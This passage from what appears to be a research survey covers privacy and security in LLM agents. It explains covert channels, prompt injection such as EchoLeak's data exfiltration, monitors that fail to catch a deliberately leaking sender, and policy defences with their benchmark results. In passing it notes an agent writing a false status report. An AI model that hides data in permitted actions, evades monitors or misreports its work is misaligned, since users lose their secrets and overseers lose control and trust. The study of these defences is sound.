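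NDAI agreements don't seem to have reached the market. Apart from the disclosure test and the Diplomacy trial, Bottazzi and Park built a prototype dating app that reveals two users' private profiles only if their agents find a good match. They dropped it as a benchmark because the profiles varied too much to score consistently.

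## What leaks while every rule is obeyed

Suppose the consultancy's wrapper has no bugs, its policy is sensible and nobody breaks its enclave. The research agent still has to tell the seller which reports it wants, and the seller may be able to guess the client's plans from that choice. People who favour fixed code, judgement or secure hardware disagree partly because they differ on how much a system like this leaks even when it works correctly.

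### The confinement problem

The question is much older than AI agents. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The program might do its job badly, which the customer can see from the wrong results, or it might pass the data to the program's owner, which usually leaves no evidence. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

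The program could save the data in a file for its owner, send it in a message, or encode it in the bill for its services. It could also vary how heavily it uses the computer, so that another program on the same machine can detect the changes in speed. Lampson called this last path a covert channel, meaning one that nobody intended for passing information at all. Recent papers on agents also use the term for information carried by permitted actions, such as opening a particular link.

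Lampson's remedy was to let the customer determine what goes into each channel. For example, the customer can compute the bill from published prices, as the consultancy's payment function does with the seller's signed catalogue. Controlling the load on the computer may require slowing the program down or adding pointless disk accesses, which can be inefficient. A more efficient option is to accept some leakage and cap it. Lampson estimated that a bill in a restricted format could carry "a few bits or tens of bits".

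### Counting the bits

A bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. An outsider who can observe $N$ different outcomes learns at most $\log_2 N$ bits from seeing which one occurs. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) uses this count to limit what a hijacked model can leak per message.

Suppose the seller offers 20 reports and the agent buys or passes on each one. There are $2^{20}$ possible outcomes, so the decisions can carry at most 20 bits, enough to distinguish about a million values. A message of 100 tokens, each chosen freely from a vocabulary of 50,000, has far more room:

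$$100 \times \log_2 50{,}000 \approx 1{,}560 \text{ bits}$$

These are upper limits, and actual leaks may be much smaller. A purchase reveals a full bit about the client's plans only if the plans alone determine it and buying and not buying are equally likely. If the agent buys whatever is well researched, its purchases mostly reveal which reports are well researched. Similarly, most sequences of 100 tokens are gibberish that a reader would notice. But it may take very few bits to reveal a secret. Five yes-or-no decisions are enough to single out one of the European Union's 27 countries.

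The wrapper can lower the limit by allowing fewer outcomes, and the consultancy's budget already does this. If each of the 20 reports costs between 35 and 50 credits, the agent can buy at most two with its 100 credits. That leaves 211 outcomes, or just under 8 bits: no purchase, one of 20 reports, or one of 190 pairs. A fixed message format works the same way. Suppose the wrapper passes only 15 set messages and replaces anything else with a standard refusal. The recipient can learn something from the refusal too, so there are 16 outcomes and each message carries at most 4 bits.

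Timing can also leak information. If the seller can distinguish four delays before each of the 20 decisions, each delay can carry 2 more bits, and the limit without a budget rises from 20 bits to 60. The wrapper can remove this channel by sending all the decisions together at a set time, in catalogue order.

Each of these limits applies to a single task. At 8 bits per task, an agent that runs twenty tasks a day can leak a daily total of 160 bits, which is more than the 128 bits in a typical encryption key.

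### What a website learns from a choice of link

Measurements show that the links an agent chooses can reveal a lot about what it is researching. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that follow links while researching a private question. In the paper's example, the question is why influenza can be more dangerous than COVID-19 for children. The agent reaches an attacker's site, which offers one reference on clinical outcomes and another on biological mechanisms. It chooses mechanisms, and on the next page it chooses immune response over pathogenesis. The attacker can now tell roughly what the agent is looking for, although the agent never sent any of the question.

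The researchers also compared six signals that a site could observe. Each test page offered four references, and the attacker tried to work out which one the agent needed. A blind guess would be right 25% of the time.

| Signal | Upper limit in bits | Trials that produced a signal (%) | Correct readings of the signal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request arrives | 1 | 95.8 | 89.6 |
| Which link the agent opens | 2 | 98.7 | 93.8 |
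| Number of requests | 2 | 90.2 | 73.5 |
| Order of requests | 2 or more | 94.1 | 67.9 |
| Timing | 2 | 87.3 | 58.6 |
| Amount of data fetched | 2 | 41.5 | 62.4 |

Signals with the same upper limit differed widely in how easy they were to read in practice. Timing was hard to read because network delays vary, while the choice of link was almost always clear.

In the main experiment, the attacker asked a series of such questions and reconstructed what the user wanted to know. Liang and colleagues tested four agents and three models on 500 questions from Stack Exchange and 378 turns of longer conversations. They scored each reconstruction from 0 to 1, deducting for missing and invented ideas. The average was 0.89 for single questions and 0.80 for profiles of the users. To carry out the attack, the attacker must get a link into a page that the agent reads.

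Four defences, including spotlighting and FIDES, lowered these scores by at most 0.03. This result is consistent with FIDES's guarantee, which allows the choice of tool calls to depend on a secret.

In a defence that worked better, the wrapper fetches a fixed amount of material regardless of the private context, and the agent then chooses from the local copies. The scores fell to 0.39 for both questions and profiles, without extra model calls. The consultancy could likewise download all of a seller's samples and compare them on its own computers, though the seller would still see what it bought.

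### How a shopping agent reveals what its owner would pay

A seller who can use such clues to work out the most a buyer would pay can charge that price. In *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), a buyer agent discussed wireless headphones with a seller agent for up to four rounds. The seller had five models, from $49.99 to $399.99. A third agent, which had no price list, then read the conversation and estimated the buyer's maximum price.

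Half the buyer agents received a budget between $50 and $500 and strict instructions not to reveal it. The other half received a description of a customer and no budget figure. The $50 customer was a graduate student for whom "every dollar matters", and the $500 customer was an audiophile who cared more about sound than price. The researchers ran 60 conversations at each of the six price levels in each group, 720 in all. The table shows the average estimates.

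| Intended maximum | Estimate from described customer | Estimate from secret budget |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $88 | $111 |
| $100 | $104 | $155 |
| $150 | $163 | $185 |
| $200 | $260 | $185 |
| $300 | $377 | $211 |
| $500 | $510 | $222 |

With a described customer, the estimate rose by about $1.00 for every extra dollar in the intended maximum. With a secret budget, it rose by only $0.21. Telling agents to keep the budget secret helped, but those with larger budgets still tended to sound richer. A real seller sees only one conversation rather than an average of 60. Estimates from single conversations came within 25% of the intended figure 58% of the time with a described customer and 36% of the time with a secret budget.

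Alavi and Nozari think the described agents leaked because they imitated their customers well. An agent shopping for a student hesitates over a $40 difference, while one shopping for an audiophile asks about technical details and doesn't object to the price. When the researchers removed jobs, hobbies and other personal details from the finished conversations, the estimate still rose by $0.93 per dollar. When they instead removed all financial language from the descriptions given to the agents, the estimate rose by $0.85.

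The experiment doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that privacy instructions can't close this channel. Only the agents with a budget had anything to keep secret, so the two groups differed in their instructions as well as in the form of the information. The researchers didn't test a described agent that was told to hide how much its customer would pay.

The described customers also had no true maximum price. The researchers assigned one to each description, and descriptions meant to suggest $300 could produce average estimates of $290 or $480. Claude Haiku 4.5 played every role, so the estimating agent may have been unusually good at inferring the maximum price of a buyer that shared its assumptions about students and audiophiles, and other models may leak more or less information.

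The results suggest that the consultancy should tell the purchasing agent as little as possible about the client. It could even keep the budget out of the agent's context, since the ledger enforces the limit. But the agent would then plan its purchases less well, and a seller who saw a payment fail could still infer that the money had run out. Alavi and Nozari suggest other defences, such as an intermediary that turns the customer's description into a generic request, but have not tested them.

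### Why inspecting every message is not enough

*Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) proves that a reviewer who reads every outgoing message often cannot detect a leak, even when the reviewer knows exactly how often each message occurs. Suppose an agent uses two harmless phrasings equally often. It might choose between them at random, which reveals nothing, or according to a private yes-or-no fact, which can reveal that fact completely. The messages have the same statistics in both cases, so to tell them apart the reviewer would need to know which private record the agent was using when it wrote each message.

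Pandey and colleagues tested this with a small model that read incident reports and chose one of 16 routes for each. A sender designed to leak revealed a private fact in all 8,192 test rounds and still routed 98.6% of reports correctly, compared with 98.9% for an honest sender. General-purpose monitors did little better than chance at distinguishing the two senders.

A fixed format limited leaks much more than inspection did. When software reduced each message to the route's name in one standard spelling, the recipient's decisions stayed the same and the message could carry at most 0.028 bits about the private fact. The sender could still signal by choosing a wrong route, but the limit depends on how often it makes mistakes, so to leak more it would have to route more incidents wrongly. Those mistakes would leave the kind of evidence that Lampson said leaks usually lack.

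The seller's order form could work the same way, containing only a report number. Contract negotiations need free text, so a fixed format won't help there.

### Comparing an agent with one that ignores injections

Permitted actions can also do harm without leaking anything. In the Aljumaily comparison, an agent allowed to write a status report wrote a false one. A strict rule such as noninterference doesn't settle which permitted actions are acceptable, because useful agents are designed to disclose information and let outsiders influence them. For instance, an assistant that sends its owner's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting violates noninterference but does what its owner asked.

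*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) therefore compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never obeys instructions in untrusted text. A leak is a pair of runs in which the attacker supplies the same text, the secrets differ, and the attacker sees different results. The real agent is relatively secure if the reference agent can also leak every pair of secrets that the real agent leaks. The attacker may supply different text to the reference agent.

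Suppose an email contains a hidden instruction to send the calendar, and the agent follows it. This leak doesn't violate relative security, because the attacker could have obtained the calendar with an ordinary meeting request. If the instruction also makes the agent send a password reset code, that does violate relative security, because no email would make the reference agent send that code.

Dongol proves that a simple monitor makes any plan relatively secure. As soon as the agent reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. The proof assumes that each injection causes a single call and that the model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance. It doesn't cover leaks through timing or the number of messages. The monitor may also keep the agent from finishing its task, since an agent that loses its email tool can't reply to what it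 has read. Relative security doesn't measure this loss, so a monitor that refuses everything would also satisfy it.

The definition also doesn't limit how much the attacker learns at once. In one of Dongol's examples, the reference agent reads a guess from the attacker and says whether it matches a secret. An injection makes the real agent send the whole secret. This still satisfies relative security, because the attacker could use the reference agent to distinguish any two secrets by guessing one of them. In practice, the attacker might need a million guesses to learn what the injection reveals in one message. Dongol's stricter version rules this out by requiring that the reference agent's input be chosen without knowledge of the secret.

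Timing can still leak information under this approach, even when a person approves the exact wording of a reply. An injection may be able to send the reply one step earlier only if it matches a secret, although the message is the same either way.

The results also cover only agents whose plan is complete before they read untrusted text, as in CaMeL. If the model chooses each call as it goes, the reference agent has no plan to follow. Tools whose reply depends on the request, such as a search engine run by the attacker, are out of scope too. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for an agent like the consultancy's, which searches the web and chooses its next step from the results.

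### Harmful actions that the reference would also take

A follow-up, *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026), applies the same comparison to what an attacker can make an agent do. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email, and an attacker can write that invoice. The definition allows hidden text in the invoice to make the agent pay Mallory instead of Bob, because the attacker could have named Mallory as the payee. It rules out text that makes the agent pay both of them, because the reference agent pays only once.

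The same reasoning applies to the false status report. If the attacker can write the document that contains the pressure reading, the reference agent would also report a false number, and the comparison would accept a report that might be dangerous. If the reading comes from a trusted sensor, the reference agent would report the true value, and the comparison would reject the false one. The owner therefore has to decide which sources to trust, as with labels.

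Another example passes both tests but is still unsafe. A support agent uses a model to check whether a customer's email contains the right credential, and sends the order details if the model outputs yes. An attacker writes "you have verified me", and the model accepts this for every customer. The reference agent can leak the same details and send the same reply, but only to someone who supplies the right credential. Dongol's third test, relative robustness, requires the same reference runs to reproduce both the leak and the action, and this agent fails it. The fix is to have the model extract the credential from the email and have ordinary code compare it with the correct one.

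### Channels missing from the rules

All these guarantees depend on a list of what outsiders can observe and which actions the monitor controls. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

In EchoLeak, a published attack that Dongol models, an email made Microsoft 365 Copilot put the user's data in the web address of an image in its reply. The user's software sent the data out when it fetched the image. A list of approved addresses didn't prevent this, because the request went through an approved Microsoft Teams address that forwarded it to the attacker. A rule covers only the channels its writers considered, and attackers may find others. The wrapper can reduce this risk by blocking every connection it doesn't explicitly allow, but allowed connections can still carry hidden information.

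### Measuring the leak

A bit count gives an upper limit on how much leaks, and a successful attack gives a lower limit. To narrow the gap, the consultancy could prepare 16 versions of Norvik's brief that differ only in the client's sector, and run the agent many times on each with the same sellers and reports. It would record everything the sellers and the search company could observe, including the order and timing of requests and any refusals. It could then train a program to guess the sector from some of the runs, and test it on the rest.

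A blind guess would be right one time in 16. If the program were right one time in four, it would be four times as likely to succeed as a blind guess, which corresponds to 2 bits by a standard measure. A better program might extract more, so 2 bits would be a lower limit.

The consultancy should run the test once with an ordinary agent and once with one that tries to leak as much as it can. The first run would measure accidental leaks, and the second would estimate how much the monitor lets through in the worst case. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) describes the second kind of test, which uses adversarial encoders to measure how much information still gets past a monitor. The system also keeps a ledger of the capacity used, because labels can miss secret data once a model has re-encoded it.

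The studies of links and shopping measured agents that were not trying to leak, while Pandey and colleagues studied a sender built to leak. Running both kinds of agent on the same tasks behind the same monitor would help settle the disagreement about fixed code and judgement. If the ordinary agent leaks far less than the one built to leak, training and protection against hijacking are very valuable. If the two leak about the same amount, the consultancy would do better to reduce what outsiders can observe.

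## Who writes the rules and what they cost

Supporters of fixed code and supporters of judgement also disagree about whether anyone can write adequate rules with tolerable drawbacks. Rules may block work the owner wanted, checking them takes computing time, and writing and updating them takes people's time. A missing rule also leaves the agent free to do harm, as with the onion contract that Claudius was ready to sign. Reducing one of these problems can make another worse. If the consultancy approves more sellers, for example, it blocks fewer good purchases but lets in more bad ones.

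### Rules written by hand

A policy language lets a developer write the rules separately from the agent's program. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe one in which each rule allows or forbids a tool under conditions on its arguments. In a simplified version of their notation, the consultancy could write:

```
allow  buy_report when { seller in ["FoodFacts", "Iberia Data"], price <= 50 }
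forbid buy_report when { price > 40 }, fallback: request user inspection
```

The software applies "forbid" rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. The agent can buy the 35- and 40-credit reports from either listed seller. The software sends requests for reports above 40 credits to an analyst, whoever the seller is, and refuses cheaper reports from unlisted sellers. The consultancy still needs its payment function to verify prices and its ledger to add up purchases.

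When developers write the rules by hand, security depends on how well they understand the task. Omissions are hard to notice because the agent's ordinary work still succeeds. In Shivakumar and colleagues' example of sending a report to Alice, the original policy allowed only public text but didn't require it to come from the tool that removes private fields, so the agent could have sent her any other public text. After they added that requirement, an attacker's text could still pass if the agent ran it through the same tool, and they needed another rule to prevent this.

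Realistic policies are much longer. The one Sistla and colleagues wrote for Tether has 24 rules and many exceptions, and they also set the sensitive files and permitted hosts for each task. They note that practical policies for SELinux, which restricts what programs may do on Linux, took about five years to develop. To catch mistakes in their own policy, they listed seven properties it should have, such as that secret data never enters the agent's context. They then used a computer to check proofs that the rules guarantee these properties. Stating seven properties is easier than inspecting 24 rules, but the proofs don't cover any property they left out.

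### Rules drafted by a model

A developer can't foresee every request, but a model can draft a policy for each one as it arrives. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes a Google prototype called Conseca that works this way. The drafting model receives the user's request, the tools' documentation and any context the developer trusts, such as email addresses and file names, but not the contents of emails or files. For each tool, the model decides whether the agent may use it, writes patterns that the arguments must match, and gives a reason in English. Ordinary code then enforces the patterns.

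In one example, Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The draft policy bans deleting emails and allows sending them if the recipient's address contains "@work.com" and the subject contains "urgent". The stated reason is that the recipient must be on the work address list, but the pattern accepts any address containing "@work.com", including one at a longer domain that starts with "work.com". The policy also blocks a reply to an urgent email with the subject "Server outage". Conseca relies on experts to check that the patterns match the reasons.

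Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 office tasks with an agent based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. On average, the agent completed 14.0 tasks without a policy, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that banned only deletion, and none with a fixed policy that banned all changes. The agent completed fewer tasks under Conseca and the deletion ban partly because they blocked steps it didn't strictly need, such as creating an empty file before writing to it, and it then got stuck.

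The researchers also planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about security problems. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. Conseca allowed forwarding only when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. This result is encouraging, but a single planted email is a very small test.

A policy drafted in advance can't anticipate a request like "do what my manager's email asks". Shi and colleagues' system, Progent, therefore revises the policy as the agent works:

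1. A model drafts the policy from the user's request and the list of tools.
2. After each tool call, a model decides whether the result might require a change. It sees the call but not the result.
3. If a change might be needed, a model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
4. A solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, checks whether the new policy allows any call that the old one refused.
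5. If it doesn't, the software adopts the new policy. Otherwise the change needs approval from a person or from a setting chosen in advance.

If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, the software adopts a new policy $P'$ without approval only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

Suppose the consultancy's policy allows purchases from two sellers, and a report contains an instruction to buy from a third. If the updating model adds the third seller, the solver detects the wider permission and the software prompts the analyst for approval. If the model only lowers the maximum price, the change takes effect immediately.

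### Whether drafting brings back reliance on the model

One objection to having a model draft the policy is that it brings back the reliance on a model that fixed code was meant to remove. The code enforces the policy exactly, but the policy is a model's guess at what the task requires. Supporters can reply that the model makes this guess before it reads anything an attacker has written. An attacker who later hijacks the agent can't change the policy.

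This reply deals with hijacking, but the model can still draft a bad policy by mistake, as the email example shows. The system's security therefore depends on the drafting model, the user's request and whatever context the developer has marked as trusted. In Conseca, that context includes file names, so an attacker who can name a file may be able to influence the draft. Tsai and Bagdasarian warn that even an email address is long enough to contain an instruction.

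Progent also has to read untrusted text when it updates a policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which seems to describe an earlier version, warns that an attack hidden in a tool's result may loosen the policy. The solver prevents this unless someone approves the change, but it doesn't stop an attacker from tightening the policy in a harmful way. If hidden text causes the updating model to remove the honest one of two approved sellers, the software will adopt the change, and the agent will be able to buy only from the dishonest one.

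Shi and colleagues' results on AgentDojo partly support the reply. Attacks on their GPT-4o agent succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 2.5% of the time with the initial draft of the rules and no updates. Most of the protection therefore came from rules written before the model read any untrusted text.

The main result, an attack success rate of 1.0%, is limited evidence about the solver because the software automatically approved every proposed widening. The low rate therefore depended on the updating model's resistance to attacks. Refusing every widening reduced the rate further, and careful human review of the draft and all widenings reduced it to zero. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so reviewing them would probably be manageable on these tasks.

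The test also left out two attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because Progent can't stop an attacker from influencing a choice among permitted options. On ASB, another benchmark, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools with names and descriptions similar to those of the tools the task needed.

### Rules inferred from past behaviour

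An owner can also record an agent's normal work and then allow only similar actions. Tsai and Bagdasarian think detectors that learn normal behaviour this way suit systems with predictable activity better than agents that take requests in everyday language. Sistla and colleagues combined this approach with rules drafted by a model. They tested the rules on recorded sessions, revised those that caused problems, and checked the proofs again.

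Inferring a policy from recordings adds those recordings to the trusted base, along with the judgement of whoever decided they were harmless. If the research agent has been putting clients' names in its searches for months, an inferred policy will probably let it continue. If the agent has bought from only five sellers, the policy may refuse a purchase from a good sixth seller.

It can also be hard to decide which refusals are mistakes. Of the 74 harmless sessions that Tether blocked, 50 involved edits to protected files that the task hadn't mentioned. In some of these, the agent was installing software, which can change the computer's list of users. Sistla and colleagues think Tether was right to flag these edits, but someone who needed the software might disagree.

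### Predictable and open-ended tasks

A benchmark makes fixed rules look better than they are if its user requests already reveal which tools the agent will need. Li, Wen and colleagues (*AgentDyn*, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan as it works. Costa and colleagues, who built FIDES, found that in more than 40% of AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks, the right steps depend on what the agent reads. The two counts probably use different definitions. Li and colleagues count "pay the bill in this file" as predictable because the request shows that the agent will read a file and send money, even though the payee's name is in the file.

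Their own benchmark has 60 tasks involving shopping, software projects and daily life, all of which require the agent to revise its plan. On average, a task takes 7.1 steps and the agent has 33 tools available, compared with 3.5 steps and 20 tools in AgentDojo. Every task also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page asking the user to log in. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without an attack and the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

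| Defence | Tasks, GPT-4o | Attacks, GPT-4o | Tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 37.8 | 51.7 | 20.6 |
| Progent | 6.7 | 1.7 | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| DRIFT | 30.0 | 0.8 | 36.7 | 1.1 |
| Spotlighting | 55.0 | 27.6 | 58.3 | 16.9 |
| PIGuard | 10.0 | 1.7 | 11.7 | 1.8 |

With Progent, the GPT-4o agent finished only 4 of the 60 tasks, compared with 32 without a defence. Li and colleagues found that Progent had trouble assigning the right permissions when there were many tools, and its errors accumulated until it blocked almost every useful one. This makes the low attack rate less impressive, since an agent that can hardly act can't do much for an attacker either. CaMeL, which completed most AgentDojo tasks, completed none of the 60.

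Defences that rely on judgement didn't solve the problem either. PIGuard, a detector that looks for injected instructions, often mistook helpful instructions for attacks. Spotlighting kept the agent useful but stopped few attacks. DRIFT, which sets rules in advance but allows some departures after a further check, kept the agent more useful than Progent did. A Llama model trained to resist injections completed 55% of tasks and let 9% of attacks succeed, which Li and colleagues consider the best balance between usefulness and security.

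These numbers come from a small benchmark and mostly from older models, though Li and colleagues report that the defences also did badly with GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 models. Li and colleagues told the agents to finish every task without asking for confirmation, so the test doesn't measure how many more tasks the agents could have completed with a person's help. They cite Progent under an earlier title, and the current version may do better.

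Predictable tasks also make defences look more secure. *AutoDojo* (2026) rewrites its attacks according to whether earlier attempts succeeded, and many defences that look strong against fixed attack texts do worse against it. Attacks succeed much more often when the user leaves details or actions to content an attacker can influence than when the user says exactly what the agent should do.

Even a low rate of false blocks can be a burden when attacks are rare. Suppose one session in a thousand is an attack, and a monitor catches every attack but blocks 4.7% of harmless sessions, as Tether did. It would block about 47 harmless sessions for each attack.

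### Computing time

Checking a request against a list of rules takes very little time, so most of the delay comes from drafting policies or working out what an action does. Conseca makes one extra model call per task, which can take seconds, though it could reuse drafts for common requests. Progent makes one call for the initial draft, another after each tool call, and one more whenever it prepares an update, so a task with seven tool calls would need between 8 and 15 extra model calls.

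Shi and colleagues don't report how long these calls take. A smaller model might be faster, but the choice of policy model also affects security. In their AgentDojo tests, the attack success rate was 1% with the best policy model and below 5% with the others.

Tether checks commands without calling a model, but its system-call tracer slowed the experiments considerably. Sistla and colleagues suggest replacing the tracer with a faster one.

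### A commercial policy service

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, began offering a policy service to all its customers in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). An agent's tool requests go through a gateway, which checks each one against rules written in Cedar, AWS's policy language, before the tool runs. The service runs outside the agent's code, so a company's security team can change the rules without changing the agent.

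Developers can write Cedar rules themselves or describe them in English for an AWS service to convert. In one AWS example, the description allows a refund agent to process refunds below $500. According to AWS's toolkit guide, the service checks the rules against the tools' definitions and uses automated reasoning to find any that are invalid, too loose or too strict. AWS tells developers to word their descriptions precisely and verify that the resulting rules match their requirements. Unlike Conseca, the service lets a developer review the rules before the agent starts work, but it doesn't write a new policy for each request.

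A limit on each refund doesn't prevent twenty refunds of $499. AWS has since added a second language, Dogwood, for rules that cover several actions. According to AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, Dogwood rules can limit how often an agent acts, require certain steps to come first, and restrict the combined effect of several calls. The consultancy would need such a rule to enforce its 100-credit budget.

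As with any monitor, the consultancy would have to block every route around the gateway. Some of the gateway's rules can depend on a model's judgement. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* describes rules that compare a score from AWS's content filters with a threshold. The comparison is exact, but the filter that produces the score becomes part of the trusted base.

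### Evidence from real deployments

Companies that use such services could measure all four costs on real work. To estimate the rate of false blocks on its own tasks, a company could first run a policy without enforcing it and have staff judge whether each action the policy would have blocked was legitimate. To find missing rules, staff would have to review a random sample of allowed actions and work out which rule could have prevented each incident.

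The company should also record delays and the hours people spend writing rules, approving exceptions and updating policies when tools change. It could compare the three ways of obtaining a policy by randomly assigning similar teams to hand-written, drafted or inferred rules. The trial would have to last several months because much of the maintenance comes after the first policy is in place.

The most useful figure might be the share of requests whose steps depend on what the agent reads. A policy drafted at the start should block little legitimate work if that share is small. But if most requests resemble those in AgentDyn, the company would have to choose between frequent approvals and looser rules.

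An estimate of what rules cost should also count the cases that rules can't decide alone. Sistla and colleagues found that 28% of sessions in one coding benchmark and 22% in another needed someone or something to interpret their content. If the proportion is similar in real work, even a company with excellent rules would still need a model or a person to judge many cases.

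## Auditing and resetting memory

People who want to limit agents also disagree about whether an owner can know everything an agent remembers and erase a chosen part of it. Most of that memory is text that software can delete, but a fact soon exists in many places, some outside the owner's control.

### Where one fact can survive

Suppose the research agent reads the 35-credit report and rejects it, and the consultancy now has to remove the report's main finding, that shoppers in Lisbon choose chilled meals by shelf life. The finding may be in any of these places:

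| Place | Can the wrapper inspect it? | Can the wrapper erase it? |
|---|---|---|
| Current context | Yes, except for encrypted items | Yes |
| Notes and summaries in the memory store | Yes | Yes, once it finds them |
| Embeddings | Only as numbers | Yes, if the index really removes them |
| The wrapper's own logs | Yes | Yes, but this may break the log |
| The model provider's logs and caches | No | No, it can only send a request or wait |
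| Backups | Yes, after loading them | Rarely one item at a time |
| Other agents that received it | Only if it runs them too | Only if it runs them too |
| Model weights, if the provider trained on it | No | No |

Wrappers find notes related to the current task by using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, cite research that recovered much of the original text from embeddings. Some search indexes only hide a deleted embedding, so anyone with the index file can restore it. The researchers also read the code of mem0, an open-source memory system, and found that its delete function writes the deleted memory's text to a second database.

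Consumer chatbots have similar gaps. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, Ohrimenko (2026) told Microsoft's Copilot a sensitive fact, removed it from the "Saved memories" list and asked Copilot to forget it. Copilot replied that it would not retain the fact, but referred to it later in the conversation because the chat history still contained it. She also deleted the messages that mentioned a user's city in Google's Gemini, but the model's later replies still revealed the city.

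Asking a model to forget facts can make it more likely to recall them. In one of Ohrimenko's tests, GPT-5 nano had its full conversation history and answered 89% of questions about certain facts correctly. After she asked it to forget those facts, it answered 95% correctly, perhaps because her requests repeated them nearer the end of the context.

Research systems don't do much better. *Always-On Agents*, a 2026 survey of persistent memory, found that most work on forgetting makes old records less likely to come up in a search without deleting them. Systems that do delete a record usually keep the summaries and embeddings made from it.

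The last row of the table is the hardest to deal with because the known methods for removing a fact from a model's weights are either very expensive or unreliable. The consultancy can avoid the problem by using a provider that doesn't train on its data. OpenAI, for example, doesn't train on business customers' data by default.

### A log that reveals changes

To find the copies, the consultancy needs a record of what the agent read and wrote. An ordinary log file won't convince the seller, because the consultancy could edit it. In a tamper-evident log, each record includes a hash, or fingerprint, of the one before. If $r_n$ is the content of record number $n$ and $H$ is the function that computes hashes, the hash of the record is

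$$h_n = H(h_{n-1},\ n,\ r_n)$$

Suppose the log contains three records:

1. The agent read the 35-credit report.
2. The agent wrote a summary of three reports.
3. The agent wrote a plan based on the summary.

Each record stores a hash of the one before it. If someone changes "35" to "40" in the first record, its hash no longer matches the hash stored in the second, and anyone who recomputes the chain will notice. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the method to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. A related structure now protects the public logs of website security certificates.

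The consultancy runs the log, though, so it could change the first record and recompute all three hashes. For this to be detectable, someone else has to hold a copy of the latest hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that checks agents' tool calls and lets its operator deposit the latest hash in outside storage that nobody can overwrite. If the consultancy sends the seller the latest hash every evening, the seller can detect changes to records from previous days, but the consultancy can still rewrite today's records undetected until it sends the next hash.

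### What a log leaves out

A hash chain protects only the records it contains. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers made 28 changes to what an agent's wrapper logged about itself, leaving out real events or inventing false ones. The wrapper's own hash chain stayed intact each time and so revealed none of the changes, while a log kept outside the wrapper revealed all 28. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents a logging system for agents, accepts this limit and says the system doesn't aim for completeness.

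This makes it easier to prove that an agent broke a rule than to prove that it kept one. A single genuine record of a forbidden purchase proves a violation, but to confirm compliance an auditor needs independent records that would have shown a violation. The seller's delivery records could help. If the seller delivered three reports for inspection and the consultancy's log shows only two, the log is missing a delivery. But the seller has no record of what happened to the text after delivery, so it can't use its records to check whether the consultancy copied a report before erasing it.

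A log also doesn't show why the model acted. It can contain the whole context and the model's answer, but the context may hold hundreds of passages, and the log doesn't show which of them affected the answer. The model's own explanation may be wrong, as it was when the agent in Waites's test explained its summary. An auditor can learn more by running the model again without one passage and comparing the answers.

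### Sources that an agent doesn't check

Provenance is useful only if someone reads it. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, tested whether agents follow the links from their memories to the original records. Each agent inherited six one-line memories from an earlier agent and could look up the sources of only two before making a business decision.

One memory contained a claim that a targeted discount had driven customers away and a warning against using it again. The source had originally supported the claim, but a newer record had since withdrawn it, and an agent that looked up the source would see both records. The agent then learned that a competitor had cut its prices again, which made the discount tempting.

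In the main run, which used six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the agents checked the source of this memory in 20% of episodes. When Nakayashiki removed only the warning from the memory, the agents checked in 67%. They seem to have treated the prohibition as settled. When the warning was out of date, 77% of their decisions still followed it.

The models could use the correction once it was included in their input. When Nakayashiki replaced one of the two sources an agent had chosen with the source containing the correction, the number of decisions that agreed with the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. Ten models from other developers also did better with this change.

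The number of checks made a large difference:

| Sources the agent could check | Checked the one that mattered (%) | Expected from random choice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 16.7 |
| 2 | 17.0 | 33.3 |
| 3 | 41.7 | 50.0 |
| 4 | 88.7 | 66.7 |

Showing the date of the latest record beside each memory didn't clearly help. But when Nakayashiki advised the agents, in one sentence, to start by checking memories that state a limit on one of the options, decisions consistent with the current record rose from 16 out of 150 to all 150.

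That perfect score probably overstates how well the advice would work elsewhere, because the scenario was artificial and the outdated warning concerned the option that tempted the agent. The study also doesn't show how often real memories go out of date.

The wrapper, which is ordinary software, could avoid much of the problem by following every link before it builds the context. A database lookup takes far less computation than having a model do the check. If a newer record has replaced the source, the wrapper can put that record next to the memory. This works only if someone marks which records replace which, as in Nakayashiki's archive. When two sellers publish conflicting figures, a model or a person has to decide which to believe.

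### Four ways to reset the agent

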